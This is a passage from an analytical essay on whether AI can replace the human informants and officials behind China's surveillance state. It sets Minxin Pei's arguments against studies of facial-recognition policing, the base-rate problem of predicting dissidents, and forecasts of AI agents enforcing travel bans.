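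If an overload makes prevention less effective, Pei expects the party to use harsher methods, so a weaker surveillance system wouldn't necessarily bring down the government. But he thinks the crackdown in Xinjiang shows that a state that abuses surveillance can produce the resistance it wanted to prevent.

### From 2022 to 2026

Pei has changed his emphasis more than his argument. In February 2022, he told Barboza that the biggest misperception about Chinese surveillance was that it was high-tech. He called it "incredibly low tech" and said the low-tech part scared him more. But in the same interview he said technology had strengthened the party's social control "tremendously", so even then he thought it mattered.

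By 2024 Pei usually described labor and organization as the backbone of surveillance and technology as an addition. When Parete asked him that October which mattered more, he said that technology gets too much attention but that the most effective approach combines it with human intelligence. This position is easier to defend than "incredibly low tech", which doesn't fit well with what he says about phone tracking.

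Pei returned to the Democracy Paradox podcast in March 2026 to discuss his next book, *The Broken China Dream*. In that episode, *Minxin Pei Warns China Has Descended into Totalitarianism* (2026), he described surveillance as one part of the party's strategy for surviving after Tiananmen, along with sharing wealth with elites, encouraging nationalism and raising living standards. He still put organization first, arguing that no regime can be truly totalitarian without a powerful party that reaches throughout society.

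Pei mentioned AI only as an industry in which China is doing well, and doubted that it could bring back broad economic growth. He didn't discuss what it might do for surveillance.

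## Whether AI can replace the human watchers

The idea that AI will make total political control possible usually combines three claims: that AI can follow people the police already suspect, that it can find challengers nobody has suspected yet, and, most boldly, that it will let rulers do without the cooperation of millions of informants, neighborhood workers and officials. A government could achieve one of these and fail at the others.

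Pei's argument is mainly about cooperation. He accepts that technology is good at following people on the watch lists, but he is more doubtful about how well it deals with unknown challengers. He told Olcott (2026), for the Financial Times investigation *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI*, that China's old system is "reactive" and bad at understanding the intentions of people it isn't explicitly watching. He was describing equipment that the police are now upgrading, so his remark leaves open whether newer AI will do better.

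### Following known suspects

The evidence is strongest for following people the police already know about. Zheng (2026), in *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide*, described a tracking platform for the police in Zhangjiakou, a city in Hebei province. The researcher behind NetAskari had found it on an unsecured web page. It was a demonstration version but contained real data, including passport photos and phone numbers of almost every foreign journalist based in Beijing around 2021. It recorded people's train seats and took in photos from the facial recognition gates at ski resorts. Some journalists had a tag that could alert the police to their arrival in the area.

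The researcher told Zheng that the police no longer need to send two or three cars after a reporter. If so, software could take over much of the work of the five-person teams Pei describes. But a demonstration can't show how often the police have stopped tailing people.

The new cameras also make footage much easier to search. Officers can type "a woman wearing a red hat" into the latest products from Hikvision, China's largest video surveillance company, and get the matching clips, whereas the previous system needed a picture to search with. A Hikvision executive told Olcott that the police no longer have to review footage manually, and industry executives said forces that had adopted the technology, notably in Hangzhou, were saving a lot of time. They work in the industry that sells the equipment, but the claim is plausible because searching video by hand is slow and repetitive.

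The upgrade is fairly cheap. Yaodu, a town in Sichuan, budgeted 900,000 yuan for 175 cameras with software that detects abnormal behavior, or about 5,000 yuan per camera. In 12 tenders that the Financial Times reviewed, budgets ranged from just under 1 million to about 10 million yuan per district. Even if all of China's nearly 3,000 county-level jurisdictions spent 10 million yuan each, the total would be about 30 billion yuan, a tenth of what analysts think the first generation cost. Some police forces keep their old cameras and replace only the servers that collect the video.

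This weakens Pei's argument that the cost of equipment will limit surveillance. He is still right that local budgets matter. AI cameras can cost up to three times as much as older ones, and some local governments have paid Hikvision late or not at all.

### Ten people in a million

Finding unknown opponents is much harder, mainly because there are so few of them. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, imagine a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If it correctly classifies 99 percent of both the threats and everyone else, it will probably catch all ten or miss one. It will also wrongly flag 1 percent of everyone else, or about 10,000 people, so only about one in every thousand people it flags will be a real threat.

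The police then have to check 10,000 people or ignore the alerts. They can make the system less sensitive, but then it will miss more real threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

At the same rates, a scan of all 1.4 billion people in China would produce about 14 million false alarms, more than the number of entries on both watch lists. China has many people who could check them. Spread across 1.4 million grids, the false alarms would come to ten names each. An attendant could visit ten people in a week, but she would probably struggle to tell whether any of them was dangerous, and 99 grids out of 100 would contain no real threat. Used this way, AI would give the human network more work, and a system that ran every day would keep producing new names.

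Better models can reduce the number of false alarms by lowering the error rate, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. The table assumes that the system still catches 99 percent of the ten real threats.

| Harmless people wrongly flagged | False alarms per million people | Real threats among those flagged |
|---|---|---|
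| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.1 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9 percent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 50 percent |

At one error per 10,000 people, the whole country would produce about 140,000 false alarms, which the police could easily check. Richer data could help reduce errors to that rate. If a second test also wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless people, and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, counting only people flagged by both reduces 10,000 false alarms to 100. In practice the mistakes would overlap, since someone who works nights, for example, may look strange in both phone and travel records. A language model could also read each flagged person's file and dismiss the obvious mistakes. Current models can probably do much of that work, so human review may not remain the bottleneck that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe.

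The error rate is harder to determine. The police have few past cases to learn from, and those involve only people they caught. Preventive repression adds to the problem because, when officers warn someone and she then does nothing, they can't tell whether the warning worked or she was harmless all along.

People also change their behavior once they know what the police look for. They use coded language or leave their phones at home, which makes a model trained on last year's data less accurate. Some future protesters also haven't yet decided to protest. Many of those who demonstrated in November 2022 were reacting to recent events, so even a better model might have found nothing in their records a month earlier.

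AI is more useful when the police start with people they know. Suppose they scan 10,000 contacts of known dissidents, of whom 100 are real threats. With 99 percent accuracy, the system finds 99 of the threats and wrongly flags 99 other people. Half of the alerts are now correct, even though the model is no better. AI can therefore find some unknown opponents, but mostly those close to people already on a list.

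Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that false alarms cause a backlash. Their main example is the pandemic health codes, which could send people into quarantine without a clear explanation. In 2022, officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from traveling to a protest. But that was deliberate abuse, so it is better evidence that officials misuse these systems than that false alarms lead to protests.

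The problem of rare cases applies much less to crowds, because the new cameras can detect people gathering and send an alert. In December 2025, the Fujian Police Academy proposed a system that would combine cameras, sound sensors and official reports to spot a "potential mass incident" as it starts, according to the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and politics. Such a system might have helped in November 2022, but even with a faster alert, officials in Shanghai would still have had to wait for instructions from Beijing.

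Other patents show how crude the prediction of individual behavior can be. A law university in Chongqing designed a risk score that rates petitioners as high risk if they have had no steady job for over a year, are homeless, or have not left the house for at least seven days. Many harmless people would meet one of these conditions. It is unclear how many of the patented systems the police will ever use.

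### What facial recognition did to unrest and police hiring

The best statistical evidence that police AI reduces unrest uses data from before the current language models. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) compared police contracts with facial recognition companies from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 reports of local unrest from 2014 to 2020. They found that police bought more of the technology in the quarter after unrest. Simply comparing unrest in places with more and less AI would therefore be misleading, because the places with the most AI are often those where people were already protesting.

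To get around this, Beraja and colleagues used local weather, which affects whether unrest breaks out, especially on days when people are protesting elsewhere in China. They used 18 weather measures to predict how much unrest each prefecture would have, then checked whether the same conditions led to less unrest where the police already had more facial recognition.

In a prefecture with one standard deviation more police AI, weather that favors unrest had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Where the police had bought both more AI and more high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by about half. Cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference either, which suggests that the reduction linked to police AI isn't simply due to some local governments being more modern.

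These figures describe how much less unrest follows from certain weather, so they don't mean that AI prevented a quarter of all unrest. The main estimate is also imprecise. Although the weather is random, the police chose where to buy the technology. The reports of unrest include demands and threats as well as protests. The study also can't show whether the police found unknown organizers, followed known ones or frightened people into staying home.

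The findings on police hiring challenge Pei more directly, since he describes technology as complementing human watchers rather than replacing them. Police forces that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. Beraja and colleagues think the technology may replace officers on patrol but still requires people to analyze the results.

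But the data cover newly hired police officers, while most of the people in Pei's account are informants, grid attendants and local officials. The result also doesn't contradict Xu's finding that security spending rose after Golden Shield, since a police force can hire fewer people and spend more on equipment. Beraja and colleagues write that their results don't mean AI is the main reason for China's political stability, though they add "(yet)".

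### Weber's answer to Pei

Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, makes the strongest case that AI will replace the human network, responding to Pei by name. Weber, a researcher at the German Council on Foreign Relations, agrees that intimidation works best when a person knocks on the door and that robots don't yet make these visits, but he thinks this weakness is temporary. He says the surveillance system has had eyes, ears and a brain but no limbs, and that the party is now trying to build them.

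Language models would replace many of the analysts. They can search footage from hundreds of thousands of cameras for a person in a green hoodie and suggest where to send patrols. East Germany's secret police collected more information than its analysts could read, a problem Weber thinks AI has made trivial. AI agents, software that can make decisions and act on them, would then enforce the rules. Drones, driverless cars and humanoid robots would do the physical work.

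In Weber's most convincing example, which doesn't need a robot, an AI agent could cancel a dissident's travel bookings, or stop her from paying for transport on her phone while still letting her buy food. The police would no longer have to send officers to stop a blacklisted petitioner's trip, and could skip some of their visits before the national legislature meets. A dissident could still get a ride from a friend, and a canceled ticket is less frightening than a police visit, but the police would need far fewer people.

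Some of what Weber describes already exists. Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei, which have about 109 million people, share data across provincial borders, and so do Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang, with 174 million. In March 2025, police in a district of Hangzhou introduced a humanoid robot called Bin Xiaoxin, which is used alongside drones and driverless cars. The same month, the computer company Lenovo launched a city management system that can carry out decisions as well as suggest them. Yichang and Wuyishan were the first two cities to get it.

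People still have an important role in each case. The police allow robots to identify suspicious behavior and guide people, but not to arrest anyone. In the two cities with the Lenovo system, people set the goals and approve crucial decisions. Weber's sources for the robot and the Lenovo system are Chinese media reports, which are good evidence that both were launched but weak evidence that they work well.

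The rest of Weber's argument is a forecast. He expects the party to set up a national command center soon and robots to start arresting dissidents. In his longest example, which he calls hypothetical, an officer tells an AI "superagent" to make sure a protest doesn't happen again. The software identifies everyone who took part, keeps them off public transport for two days and warns their friends to avoid them. It also makes the protesters spend an hour a day with another agent that questions and indoctrinates them. Officials get involved only if something unusual happens.

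More recent reports show robots doing simpler work. *China harnesses AI to improve grassroots governance* (People's Daily Online, August 2026) shows a humanoid robot directing traffic in Handan, Hebei. It also describes an AI agent for a Shanghai subdistrict, but only as a preview at a conference. In *AI-empowered safety*, published in the state magazine Beijing Review, Ji (2026) calls AI a main driver of growing public safety and notes that criminal cases fell by 12.8 percent in 2025, though the fall alone doesn't show that AI caused it. The article's photograph shows another robot on traffic duty, in Shenzhen.

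Political pressure may also lead police forces to buy systems before knowing whether they work. The police minister told forces in 2024 to upgrade their equipment and move toward predictive policing. The New York Times' *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream* described an obvious government push for AI at a security conference in 2025. Sales at such events are therefore weak evidence of what the technology can do.

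Robots can't yet make arrests, but that isn't a good reason to dismiss Weber's forecast. AI and robotics are improving quickly, and his argument about analysts and travel bans depends mostly on existing software. His forecast is weakest where it requires machines to frighten or persuade people face to face.

Weber doesn't think any of this will make the party secure. In 2024, tens of thousands of students in Henan began cycling at night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng, about 65 kilometers away. Officials could watch the rides on camera for weeks, but they misjudged how popular the rides would become. They let the rides continue until the cyclists blocked the highway, then abruptly stopped them.

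### Whose cooperation the party still needs

Weber also thinks AI will help the leadership bypass local officials, who play down riots and exaggerate their successes to win promotion. Beijing could get more accurate information directly from street cameras. Weber's point answers part of Pei's argument, because the party divides surveillance among several agencies partly to avoid depending on any single source of information.

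Rinaldi and Mei (2026) are more skeptical in *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, published by the American research organization RAND. They describe intelligentization, the official Chinese term for building AI into security work, as a workaround rather than a restructuring. Xi has centralized political authority over domestic security, but the bureaucracy that carries it out is still fragmented. AI platforms can give Beijing a better view of what its agencies are doing without making them work together.

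Even the better view that AI provides depends partly on local officials. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that officials will suppress alerts when their superiors want stability and inflate them when their superiors want vigilance. People also decide where to put the cameras and how to respond to alerts. AI makes it harder to hide a riot on a main street, but it is less useful for learning why people are angry or whether a local official caused the problem.

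Many of the new systems also rely on the human network for data. The China Media Project found that several patents describe systems that use reports from grid workers. Huawei, for example, has applied to patent a way to pinpoint where grid workers took their photographs. These systems could make each report more useful, but people would still have to write the reports.

Online censorship is probably the best test of whether AI can replace the analysts, because everything the censors need to check is already digital. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party's AI*, found that AI now does much of this work in China and can delete banned material within seconds. But their review of more than 100 job advertisements for censors found that companies still wanted people for cultural and political judgment. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly describes AI doing the first scan and people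 deciding cases that are ambiguous, often because users write in slang or code. Ryan and colleagues expect the need for human reviewers to shrink, and recent progress in language models makes that likely.

AI will have a harder time replacing human watchers where nothing is recorded. China's new Ethnic Unity Law forbids parents from teaching their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) argues that only AI could realistically provide the labor to enforce such a broad law. That may be true of online posts and messages, but a street camera can't hear what parents say at dinner. The state would need a device in the home, or a teacher or neighbor willing to report what a child repeats.

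AI will probably still reduce the number of people whose cooperation the party needs. Following someone around the clock takes a team, but a few companies and officials can stop that person from buying train tickets. Relying on fewer people could, however, bring back the danger that distributed surveillance helps the party avoid. The operators of a national command center that could track and restrict anyone would have more power than any Chinese security agency has today, and the leadership would have to trust them.
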